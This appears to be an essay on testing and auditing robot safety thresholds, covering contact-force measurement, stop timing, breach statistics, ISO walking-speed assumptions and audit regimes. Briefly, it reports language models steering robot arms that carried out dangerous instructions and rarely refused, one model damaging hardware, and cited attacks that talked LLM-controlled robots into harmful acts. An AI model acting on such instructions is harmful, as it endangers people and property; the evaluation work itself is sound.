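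The way the tester mounts the device can change the reading more than the device's own error does, because a hand hit by a robot moves away and a device bolted to a bench stays put. Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 15 kg hits the back of a hand at 0.25 m/s. TS 15066 gives a hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg, so the spring model predicts a force of about 52 N. A fixed device would read about 265 N. In the soft-skin experiments, the device was on a sliding mass that weighed 5.3 kg in total, which would give about 135 N. A tester who wants the force on a free hand has to convert readings from the fixed or sliding device. IFA adjusts the signal using data from human subjects and corrects for the speed of the collision.

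ISO/PAS 5672, *Robotics* (2023), sets out test methods for clamping and impacts. It covers fixed devices with a conversion, devices with a moving part, calibration, and where to place the device. Vincent and Dossogne (2021) explain in *Testing pressure and force in collaborative robot applications* that the project was meant to expand the methods in Annex N of the draft ISO 10218-2. Integrators can use the document alongside Annex N of the 2025 edition. It applies to professional robots in industry and services, but not to consumer or medical robots, although testers may use its methods for them.

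ISO/PAS 5672 doesn't specify how to identify the contacts that need testing, so the integrator has to find the worst ones from the risk assessment, such as a place where the gripper could press a hand onto the bench or where a narrow edge leads the movement. The contact with the highest force isn't always the worst, because the limits vary by body part. Under the limits that Behrens and Pliske proposed, a blunt 60 N clamping force would pass on the forearm, where the limit is 100 N, but fail on the jaw, where it is 50 N. The arm's effective mass also changes as it folds and stretches, so the tester should try several positions around the suspected worst one, with the heaviest permitted load.

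Little has been published on how much results vary between devices or laboratories. IFA claims high precision and reproducibility for its instrument, but IFA also developed it. The commercial device's 3 N error covers only its force reading, not differences in mounting, pad wear or the choice of test point. Pressure is probably less reproducible than force, judging by how much the Mainz and Fraunhofer pressures for the abdomen differed. Until several laboratories test the same robot and publish how much their results vary, it is safest to treat a result just under the limit as inconclusive.

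### Timing a stop

To check a separation distance, the tester needs to know how long the machine takes to stop after a person enters the protected area. Ding and colleagues divided this time into parts for their walking humanoid and recorded the source of each figure.

| Stage | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Settings |
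| Safety controller completes a cycle | 15–40 ms | Measured |
| Wireless message reaches the robot | 30–39 ms, with a limit of 192 ms | Measured; limit from the settings |
| Robot's software receives the command | 5–20 ms | Measured |
| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 0.3–1.0 s | Measured on video |

The longest measured times plus the data-sheet and configured delays add up to 1.12 s, which matches Ding and colleagues' reported worst case of about 1.1 s. But a wireless message may take up to 192 ms before a watchdog timer forces a stop. Using that limit gives 1.27 s, close to the slowest stop they saw when they cut the connection. In the extra 0.15 s, a person could walk another 24 cm.

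The test plan puts the video and the controller logs on a shared clock so the tester can match the electrical signal to the visible stop. An ordinary camera at 30 frames a second can mistime the stop by 33 ms, long enough for a person to walk 5 cm, so a faster camera is worth using.

A safety distance has to allow for delays longer than the average. In *LACART* (2026), a paper on collision avoidance, the position data were 62.44 ms old on average. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels 6.24 cm in that time, but the paper warns that this isn't a worst case. If the data are occasionally 200 ms old, the robot travels 20 cm. Even if the distance is based on the 99th-percentile delay, one reading in a hundred will be older than that, and a controller that runs 100 times a second would get one every second on average.

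Testers also need to check which part of the stop they have timed. *Athena* (2026) describes a rescue robot with a wireless emergency stop. Its developers switched the stop a thousand times in each of five conditions, including through a building wall. They timed how long the power took to come back on after they released the stop, reasoning that a radio message takes equally long whether it cuts the power or restores it. This is a sound test of the radio link, but the result isn't a stopping time because it leaves out the time for the voltage to fall and for the robot to stop moving.

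In *Radar-Native Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a robot approached a stationary object ten times. The predicted stopping distance was 0.758 m, and the robot stopped between 0.760 and 0.800 m away, slightly on the safe side each time. The experimenters measured the stopping distances with the robot's own radar, corrected for an offset, so a radar error could affect both where the robot stopped and the measured distance. A tape measure or a separate camera would give a measurement independent of the radar.

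### When the measurements go out of date

A stopping test measures how the machine stops on the day of the test. A heavier load takes longer to stop with the same brakes, and brakes weaken as they heat up and wear. Dust on a lens makes position measurements less certain, and new software can add delay.

In the example from Yang and colleagues, these changes together increase the robot's required distance from 1.90 to 2.86 m. The person walks at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves at 1.0 m/s in both columns. The other inputs are illustrative values, not measurements from a real robot.

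| | When installed | On the day |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.20 s | 0.26 s |
| Braking | 2.0 m/s² | 1.2 m/s² |
| Person's travel | 1.6 × (0.20 + 0.50) = 1.12 m | 1.6 × (0.26 + 0.83) = 1.75 m |
| Robot's travel while reacting | 0.20 m | 0.26 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.25 m | 0.42 m |
| Intrusion and position uncertainty | 0.33 m | 0.43 m |
| Required distance | 1.90 m | 2.86 m |
| Clearance at a measured 2.0 m | +0.10 m | −0.86 m |

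The robot's braking distance is 17 cm longer, and it also takes a third of a second longer to brake, during which the person keeps walking. A tester who measured only braking distance could therefore underestimate the change. To be safe at 2.0 m in this condition, the robot would have to slow from 1.0 to about 0.62 m/s.

A software update can cause a similar problem without affecting how well the robot does its job. In another hypothetical example from Yang and colleagues, new camera firmware leaves the robot's success rate at 96 per cent but raises the 99th-percentile delay from 72 to 128 ms, past the 100 ms deadline. At the speeds in the table, the extra 56 ms adds about 15 cm to the required distance. Yang and colleagues recommend first running an update without letting it move the robot, then trying it on a few machines, and restoring the old version if the update breaks limits set in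 advance.

Changes to the building can also affect a mobile robot. A new floor cleaner can make its wheels slip, and extra wireless devices can slow its messages. People may not think to tell the person responsible for the robot about these changes, so some measurements need to be made on a fixed date as well as whenever a listed change occurs.

These checks work only if somebody records exactly what they tested, including the software versions, calibration and load. Memmesheimer and colleagues carried out no safety tests in the final, public phase of their project because, they said, the robots hadn't changed. But they also write that the robots were under continuous development and that nobody had systematically recorded the software versions. The robots may not have changed in any way that mattered, but nobody can confirm that from the records.

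### What a separate safety layer proves

If a robot has a separate safety layer, the tester can replace the learned policy with a simple program that always drives the robot at full speed towards a dummy, and check that the layer stops it. This avoids having to try the policy in every situation. If the layer handles the worst command from every direction, the policy's own choices matter much less.

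The result depends on several conditions. For example, the layer may keep the robot at the required distance from a person provided that the person's position is measured to within 10 cm, the data is no more than 0.2 s old and the robot can brake at 2.0 m/s². The tester can measure each of these separately. The result still holds after the policy is retrained, as long as the new policy sends commands in the same form and doesn't delay the layer. But no command will keep the rule if a person steps out from behind a pillar 1 m from a robot that needs 1.9 m to stop safely, so the layout of the room has to prevent that.

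The layer can protect only the people its sensors detect, and it must also react to the right object. In a second experiment, the radar robot had stopped 0.78 m from a stationary object when another object approached from 1.69 m away. The robot backed away from the farther object because its radar measured speed. A version that considered only the nearest object based its speed limit on the stationary one, and a version that assumed nothing else was moving never backed away. A test with a single stationary dummy would probably not have revealed the difference between these versions.

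Measuring the distance only at intervals can also miss a breach. If a system records the distance ten times a second while a person and a robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s, the gap closes by 26 cm between readings.

### Evaluation tools for robots

*Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) presents a free software framework that makes it quicker to test AI models that control robots. The framework prepares a robot for each trial, runs the model and records the model's inputs and actions. After the first set-up, testing another model took three to eight hours.

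In one test, six leading language models controlled a pair of robot arms and received four dangerous instructions. Four of the models usually refused to stab a baby doll. No model refused any of the other three instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner, more than once in 20 trials. This is good evidence that these models often carry out dangerous instructions, but much weaker evidence about rare behaviour, because a model that never refused in 20 trials could still refuse up to 14 per cent of the time.

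The experiment measured refusals rather than distances. A tester could use the same framework for a separation rule, but would also need to measure reliably where people are. The framework also includes guards, small programs that change or block a command before the robot carries it out. Guards are useful because a model can damage the hardware. Leet and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so and the testing had to stop. But results with guards switched on reflect both the model and the guards, so the test report should list the guards used.

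Other tools test perception. Yang and colleagues describe S2R-Bench, which measures driving software's perception in bad weather and with real sensor faults. They warn that such benchmarks can't show that a different robot is reliable somewhere else.

### Counting rare breaches

Suppose a robot keeps its distance in every one of n independent encounters. If its true chance of a breach is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest breach rate that the record leaves plausible, known as the 95 per cent upper bound:

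p ≈ 3/n

If a robot completes 300 encounters without breaking a rule, the tester can conclude only that its breach rate is probably below 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a breach, which is more than 62 eight-hour days of testing at one encounter a minute. If the robot breaks the rule once, the tester needs about 47,000 encounters in total to support the same claim. If the developer changes the robot in response, the count should start again.

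Even one violation in 10,000 encounters may be too many. At that rate, a robot that meets people 500 times a day would break its rule about every 20 days.

The calculation assumes independent encounters, but trials on the same afternoon share the same light, temperature and calibration. Yang and colleagues correct for this with a formula from survey statistics:

effective n = n/(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

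- m is the number of trials in each session.
- ρ (rho) measures how similar the results within a session are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

With 300 sessions of 100 trials and a within-session correlation of ρ = 0.1, the 30,000 encounters are equivalent to only about 2,750 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. Adding trials to each session would help very little, so the tester should add days and places instead.

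The mix of encounters matters too. If one in a thousand involves a crouching child, 30,000 encounters include about 30 such children. Even if the machine keeps its rules with all of them, that shows only that its breach rate for crouching children is probably below 10 per cent. A tester who cares about that case has to test it far more often than it would occur naturally.

A robot that sometimes fails can still meet a looser limit, so it helps to record the number of failures and trials as well as whether the robot passed. In an example from Yang and colleagues, 4 unsafe actions in 1,500 trials give an upper bound of 0.61 per cent on the rate of unsafe actions, and 10 in 2,000 later give 0.85 per cent. Both are below a limit of 1 per cent, but the later result is much closer to it, though the change could be due to chance.

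### What simulation can add

A computer can run a million simulated encounters overnight. If none contains a breach, the upper bound on the simulated robot's breach rate is 3 in a million. That bound is little evidence about the real robot unless the simulation matches it. If the simulated robot brakes at 2.0 m/s² and the real one manages only 1.2, all million encounters contain the same error.

Yang and colleagues recommend reporting the difference between the simulated and real success rates, along with its uncertainty. They cite some studies in which the rates differed substantially and others in which the rates agreed closely after researchers had matched the simulator to the robot. For rare breaches, however, this comparison doesn't save any work, because confirming a simulated rate of 1 in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of the real encounters that the simulation was supposed to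 replace.

Validating the simulator's parts is more practical. A tester can measure the real robot's stopping distances, delays and detection errors in a few hundred trials, and check that the simulator reproduces them, including the worst ones. The simulator can then combine them in far more ways than anyone could stage. It can also search for the most dangerous combinations, which the tester can try on the real machine with a dummy. The result still depends on the simulated people behaving like real ones, which measurements of the robot can't confirm.

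### Passing a test of the wrong rule

Suppose a tester sends a dummy towards the UR3 at 1.6 m/s 30,000 times, and the arm always stops before the dummy covers the 0.8 m. The robot has kept its rule in these tests, but they are no evidence that the arm would stop in time for a running child if the owner moved it to a school.

Contact tests have the same weakness. A robot that never presses on the breastbone with more than 80 N, the limit the Fraunhofer researchers proposed, would pass every test, although that force would hurt most women. More tests wouldn't reveal either problem, because the walking speed and force limit they use come from the rules.

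## Auditing the rules themselves

A product tester takes a threshold as given and checks whether the machine keeps to it. Someone auditing the rules asks whether the threshold is a good one. For the walking speed behind the UR3's 0.8 m, an auditor would ask:

- where the 1.6 m/s came from;
- whom the researchers timed, and under what conditions;
- which other speeds the committee considered, and why it rejected them;
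- who gains from a shorter distance, and who is more likely to get hurt;
- what would make the committee change the speed.

The answers, if anyone wrote them down, are mostly in documents. A speed with no recorded source may be adequate, but nobody can tell whether it still applies when different people start using the room.

### A record for the walking speed

An auditor can record the answers for each threshold on one page. The example below covers the walking speed and draws mainly on two sources: CEN's *Safety of machinery* (2008), an amended edition of the European standard EN 999, and ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855. "Unknown" means the freely available parts of these standards don't give the answer.

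| Entry | Walking speed in ISO 13855 |
|---|---|
| Value | 1.6 m/s |
| Source | Data on approach speeds, according to EN 999; original studies unknown |
| Population | Groups likely to be found in European countries, in industrial settings; number, age and sex of the people timed unknown |
| Percentile or worst case | Unknown |
| Known exclusions | Running, jumping, falling; anyone under 14 |
| Alternatives rejected | Unknown |
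| Effect of a 10% increase | Adds 5 cm if the machine stops in 0.3 s, 11 cm if it takes 0.7 s, 18 cm if it takes 1.1 s |
| Who gains from a lower value | Firms that want faster robots or smaller cells |
| Who bears the risk | People who approach faster than the value |
| Decision-maker | ISO/TC 199, with the European committee CEN/TC 114; individual experts unknown |
| Dissent | Unknown |
| Review date | None given; ISO's five-year cycle implies late 2029 |
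| Trigger for earlier revision | Unknown |

Buying the standards may fill some of these gaps. The 2024 edition has an annex explaining its formulae and values, and EN 999 has one on walking speeds and stride lengths, but the free previews include neither.

For the 2010 edition, ISO stated that it had set the intrusion distance using body measurements from the 5th to the 95th percentile of people aged 14 and over. The most important gap is that the accompanying notes give no percentile for the walking speed.

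An auditor can estimate a percentile from other studies. In *Reference Values for Habitual and Fast Gait Speed in Singapore Adults*, researchers timed 379 people over 4 m. The median speed was 1.08 m/s at their usual pace and 1.55 m/s at their fast pace, and the middle half of the fast speeds fell between 1.40 and 1.70 m/s. If the speeds follow a bell curve, 1.6 m/s covers more than 99 per cent of these people at their usual pace but only about 59 per cent at their fast pace. It would cover fewer of Bohannon's volunteers, whose fast pace was higher. The entry for the percentile therefore has to include the group and the pace. Where people were measured may matter too, since Murtagh, Mair and colleagues (2020), in *Outdoor Walking Speeds of Apparently Healthy Adults*, warn that indoor measurements are unlikely to reflect the pace people choose outdoors.

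*3D detection zone* (2026), published by Germany's accident insurers (DGUV), reports that the standard's speeds for reaching and stepping rest partly on old studies, mainly of people feeding machines such as presses. DGUV's research institute, IFA, then had 20 people assemble parts at a real turntable beside a virtual robot, for 40 work cycles each. DGUV concluded that the results confirmed both the walking speed and the 2.0 m/s hand speed.

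This is useful evidence about people doing assembly work at a single station, but weak evidence about someone hurrying down a corridor. The sample is also only 20 people, so even if none of them had ever exceeded 1.6 m/s, up to 14 per cent of people doing the same job might.

### Which number to check first

Knowing the effect of a 10 per cent change in an input helps an auditor decide where to spend time. In a DGUV example, a camera above a robot detects people and the robot stops in 0.3 s. If the camera reliably detects only objects at least 70 mm across, it can miss an arm, so the safety distance must include 85 cm for an outstretched arm and comes to 1.45 m. A camera that detects 55 mm objects will detect the upper arm, so the allowance covers only the forearm and hand, and the distance falls to 0.97 m.

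Raising the walking speed by 10 per cent adds only 5 cm to either distance. The speed would have to double to make as much difference as the better camera does. In this cell, the auditor should therefore start with the evidence that the camera detects 55 mm objects. The walking speed deserves more attention for a robot that takes 1.1 s to stop.

### A limit with better evidence

The public record is fuller for another number in the same standard, the maximum gap beneath a sensor that watches a horizontal zone above the floor. Someone could crawl through this gap. The 2010 edition allowed up to 300 mm. The new edition reduces this to 200 mm where the sensor is used only to detect a whole person, and allows 300 mm only if a risk assessment shows that this is adequate.

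IFA tested the gap on 43 school pupils aged 14 and over. It chose pupils because they are the smallest people the standard covers. At 300 mm, 41 of the 43 could crawl underneath. At 250 mm, 30 of 41 could, and at 200 mm only one could. An auditor can therefore fill in the population, the worst case and the result. The entries for source and dissent would still be incomplete, because DGUV doesn't say whether these tests led to the change or whether anyone argued for keeping 300 mm.

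DGUV names Pilz, a maker of safety sensors, among those who helped develop its publication. A sensor maker has useful knowledge and a commercial interest in which sensors the rules favour. Naming Pilz lets readers consider both.

### Who took part, and when the number comes up again

In the 2024 edition, ISO lists the groups with a stake in the standard, starting with manufacturers and health and safety bodies. It then lists others the level of safety can affect, including employers, trade unions, organisations for people with special needs, and consumers. ISO says all of them had "the possibility to participate" in the drafting. An auditor would ask which groups took part, what they objected to and how the committee replied.

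Revision can be slow. Genorma, a catalogue of standards, shows that ISO marked the 2010 edition for revision in January 2020, and the replacement came out almost five years later.

A new ISO project could provide a reason to review the walking speed sooner. Its committee, which handles ergonomics rather than machinery, will define how to measure normal, steady walking. BSI's *ISO/NP 25915-1 Basic human locomotion speed for ergonomic design* says the project is needed because researchers measure walking in different ways, which makes it hard to derive a standard speed from their results. ISO's summary, *Basic human locomotion speed for ergonomic design*, warns that machinery may not stop in time if its safety features don't match the upper limit of human speed. The method won't supply that limit, because people in a hurry may not walk steadily. But it would let ISO/TC 199 compare studies from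 different countries, so the record could list the project's completion as a review date.

### What an auditor needs to see

A record is only as good as the documents behind it. An auditor needs access to:

- every parameter value, including controller gains and weights as well as distances;
- a dated history of changes, with the reason for each;
- logs of stops, overrides and near misses;
- the text of the standard and the committee's reasons for its numbers;
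- for rules made at run time, the prompts, the model versions and the rules that the model produced.

The change history matters because one cell can have several thresholds over its life. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, for example, describes shortening the safety distance in one of several cells. After an injury in such a cell, investigators would first need to know which distance was in force.

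Auditors can also use logs to test the assumptions behind a rule before anyone gets hurt. A robot cell that tracks people with a camera already measures how fast they approach. If 30 of 1,000 recorded approaches were faster than the 1.6 m/s assumed in the standard, that assumption would cover about 97 per cent of approaches in that room. Most systems can work without storing these measurements, so somebody has to decide in advance to keep them.

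*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring robots on how complete such logs are. A full log would show who requested an action, what carried it out, which check the system applied and whether a person overrode it. The paper also proposes measuring how quickly a person can take over and whether a robot stays within its limits after a software upgrade. These are sensible things to measure, though a complete log only makes a badly chosen threshold easier to find and doesn't correct it.

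Auditors need the car's recordings as well as the company's summaries. In 2024, Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report with federal investigators about a pedestrian its taxi had dragged in San Francisco. The report left out the dragging, which the car's recordings showed.

The EU's Machinery Regulation requires some of these records. Machines must keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. Software-based safety systems must keep data on their safety decisions for a year, which is short for studying a rare type of accident. Authorities can demand the logs, and if necessary the source code, if they give reasons. An injured worker's expert has no such right under the Regulation and would have to go through a court or persuade the authority to act.

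### Secrecy and security

Companies' trade-secret objection to openness is weak for thresholds, because a competitor can buy a robot, walk towards it and measure where it stops. The reasons behind a threshold are harder to discover from outside, but they are also what people at risk most need to see. Companies have a better case for protecting training data, source code and sensor designs.

Security is a more serious concern. Perlo and colleagues describe attacks in which people talked robots controlled by language models into harmful actions, and having the exact prompt makes such an attack easier to prepare. Logs also raise a privacy problem, because video of near misses shows identifiable workers, and an employer could use it to check how hard they work.

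The public and the auditor can therefore have different access. The company would publish the thresholds, their sources, the exclusions and the number of incidents. The auditor would see the prompts, code and raw logs under a confidentiality agreement, and would publish a finding on whether this material supports the public figures. If the company withholds anything from the auditor, the audit report should name it, because readers may otherwise assume that the auditor checked it.

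### Who pays and who chooses

An auditor who needs the company's next contract has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that checked their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, describes an experiment with 473 plants there. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants polluted less.

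The result should apply well to measurements such as stopping times, which a second engineer can repeat, but less well to judgements about a percentile, which can't be checked against a measurement. Publishing the reasoning matters more for these judgements, because outsiders can then assess it.

Under a similar arrangement for robots, manufacturers would pay into a fund and a public authority would assign the auditors. A manufacturer could correct factual errors before publication but couldn't block the report. The authority should keep the power to stop a machine, since it answers to a court and can weigh the auditor's findings against other evidence. If the authority doesn't have to respond to the report, the manufacturer can ignore it.

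### Five kinds of assessment

None of the existing routes to approval meets all these conditions.

| Route | Who assesses | Who usually pays | Who can stop the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Manufacturer or integrator | The same firm | Authorities, usually after sale |
| Notified body | Organisation authorised by an EU state | Manufacturer | The body, by refusing a certificate; authorities |
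| UL 4600 | Assessor independent of the developers, possibly inside the firm | Developer | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires conformance |
| UN rules on automated driving | Approval authority or a testing organisation it designates | Manufacturer | Approval authority |
| Supplier's laboratory | Company that sells parts of the system | Supplier or its customers | Nobody, unless a customer insists on a pass |

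Most industrial robots in the EU can be sold under self-declaration, which means the same firm assesses the robot, signs the declaration and keeps the technical file for the authorities. This is cheap, and the assessment is done by people who know the machine, but the firm both chooses the threshold and judges whether it is justified.

From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that carry out safety functions. Machines with such systems built in also need a notified body, but it assesses only those systems. A camera that learns to recognise people and stops a robot arm when it detects one would need outside assessment. An arm with a learned policy and an ordinary light curtain wouldn't need it because of the policy, since the light curtain performs the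 safety function.

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A manufacturer could argue that a network that stops learning before sale falls outside the requirement, so a buyer should ask which interpretation the manufacturer used. Where a harmonised standard covers the threshold, the notified body will normally check that the manufacturer applied the standard. It would therefore check that the manufacturer used 1.6 m/s without reassessing that number. Notified bodies can also miss fraud. TÜV Rheinland had approved the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, while PIP was secretly filling implants with industrial silicone.

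UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, including self-driving cars, first published in 2020. The developer writes a safety case, and an independent assessor checks whether the evidence supports it. The standard contains long lists of hazards and weaknesses that the safety case should address, which makes omissions easier to spot. But it sets no required level of safety and doesn't cover what counts as ethical behaviour on the road. As with IEEE 2846, an assessor can question the braking a developer assumed but has no required value to compare it with.

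The UN has now taken a similar approach to vehicle approval. Its forum for vehicle regulations adopted two texts on fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One is a UN Regulation, numbered 185 in the amendments listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise each other's approvals. Countries have six months to object, so it can't take effect before about the start of 2027. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries outside that agreement, such as the US, can use as a basis for their own rules.

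Both drafts rely on an audited safety management system, a safety case and monitoring after approval. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the drafts depended on these more than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an American law firm's summary of the draft, also notes that it avoids using a single clear-cut measure. The draft's general benchmark was a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

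This gives auditors more room to question a threshold than UN Regulation 157 does, because they can reject the developer's reasons as well as its test results, but it also gives them less to enforce. Two authorities could accept different following gaps as careful driving, and under the 1958 agreement the more lenient approval would also be valid in the other country. Publishing the accepted values would let outsiders notice the difference. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA called the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation" of the technology.

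Some suppliers have opened their own laboratories. Nvidia, which sells chips and software for cars and robots, announced one in 2025 and now runs it under the name Halos. It inspects how other firms' products work with Nvidia's systems, covering functional safety, cybersecurity and AI. Its accreditation by the American body ANAB is evidence that it follows a competent procedure, but Nvidia earns money when the products it inspects succeed. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, excludes an organisation that designs or supplies the items it inspects from the most independent category. Nvidia's knowledge of its chips makes the laboratory well suited to finding technical faults, but someone else should decide how much risk is acceptable.

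### What published audits have covered

The clearest outside examination of a self-driving car's thresholds came after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents for the US government, had access to the car's data and published its findings in 2019.

Uber's software waited one second after detecting an emergency because the company worried about braking for false alarms. At about 19 m/s, the car could travel about 19 m in that time. The software also limited emergency braking to 7 m/s², and if that wasn't enough to avoid a crash, it warned the operator and slowed only gradually. Uber removed the one-second delay after the crash. Investigators could judge these numbers because they had the values, the reason for the delay and a record of what happened.

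Regulators have also challenged a threshold before anyone was hurt. In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because its test software let them roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. US road safety officials had objected that the law requires a full stop, and the dispute was short because the threshold was an explicit number.

Audits that companies commission tend to cover things other than the distances their vehicles keep. After the San Francisco accident, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and published its report in January 2024. Much of the report is about what Cruise told regulators, although the engineering firm Exponent also traced why the car pulled over after the collision. In 2025, Waymo announced that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance. Those audits concerned how Waymo runs the programmes,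 and the announcement didn't give the following gaps or passing distances its cars use. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found far fewer than for human drivers. That is good evidence about overall safety, but it can't show whether a particular distance is well chosen or how the remaining risk is divided.

For robots, the public usually sees a certificate instead of a report. Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) announced that SGS Fimko, a Finnish testing company, had certified a fenceless arm that moves at up to 10 m/s. Its safety functions, such as slowing when something comes near, are rated Performance Level d for reliability, which corresponds to one dangerous failure every 1 million to 10 million hours. The announcement gives no separation distance. The certificate covers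 the arm and its controls, so whoever installs the arm still has to justify the distance for the room.

Ding and colleagues set a better example by stating that they don't claim a certified safety level for their whole humanoid system or a validated failure rate for the robot's own part in stopping. Readers can therefore see where an auditor should look next.

### When an audit becomes paperwork

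The more documents a company has to produce, the easier it is to mistake complete paperwork for proof that a machine is safe. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the danger, largely because everyone involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A firm hired as an independent adviser had endorsed the work without checking it properly.

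The threshold record could fail in the same way. A company could fill in every box by entering "expert judgement" under source and "none" under dissent. Precise figures can mislead as well. Eide and Holt propose that a robot earn more autonomy after 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which means at most one intervention in all. A robot with exactly one could still have a true rate of nearly 1.2 per 100 hours, almost five times the limit. Eide and Holt describe their values as proposals without empirical validation and want to revise them as evidence comes in.

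The reply to this criticism is that outsiders can check a specific public claim. One video can disprove a company's claim that its cars stop for every school bus with its lights flashing, but nobody can disprove a claim that they behave carefully around school buses. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that cameras on its buses had recorded Waymo's cars illegally passing them 19 times that school year. It reported further violations after Waymo had updated the software, and Waymo issued a recall in December.

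UL 4600 requires developers to track measurements that would show when a claim in the safety case is false. For a claim that people approach at no more than 1.6 m/s, developers could track the share of recorded approaches that are faster.

The reply is convincing for self-driving cars in the US, where companies must report certain crashes to the federal government and the public can read much of the data. It is much weaker for robots. Factories rarely publish near misses, and a bruise may never be recorded. Incident counts also need to be compared with operating hours, because five contacts in a thousand hours call for a different response than five in a million. Critics are right that, without compulsory reporting of both incidents and operating hours, an audit of a robot's thresholds will consist mostly of reading what the company wrote.

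### Revising a threshold after an incident

After an injury, investigators first have to find out whether the machine complied with its safety rule. If a worn brake let the arm travel too far, the integrator should repair the brake and inspect more often. If the arm stopped as intended but a running visitor still reached it, the approach speed assumed in the rule was too low for that room. The second case is easy to overlook because every component passed its test.

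Eide and Holt propose that a minor injury or near miss should automatically suspend the robot's permission to do that task at that site, and that an injury needing treatment should end it. This protects people quickly and doesn't depend on a manager who wants the robot running. But it acts on only one robot, and people at other sites that use the same threshold also need to know about the incident.

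The integrator can lengthen the distance the same day, while changing the standard may take years. On a timescale between these, a manufacturer can warn customers or change a default setting. In November 2023, for example, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

A record can state in advance what will trigger a review of the rule. For the 1.6 m/s approach speed, an employer might require a review if more than 1 per cent of recorded approaches are faster, or after any contact that occurs while the machine is complying with the rule. The 1 per cent is a value judgement and needs its own justification. Setting the trigger before an incident makes it harder for a firm to decide afterwards that the incident didn't count.

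Requests to loosen a threshold need the same care. A firm may ask for a shorter distance because it has gone five years without an injury. If people rarely came near the robot, that record is little evidence about what would happen at the shorter distance. The auditor should ask how many people approached, how fast they moved and how much room they had left when the robot stopped.
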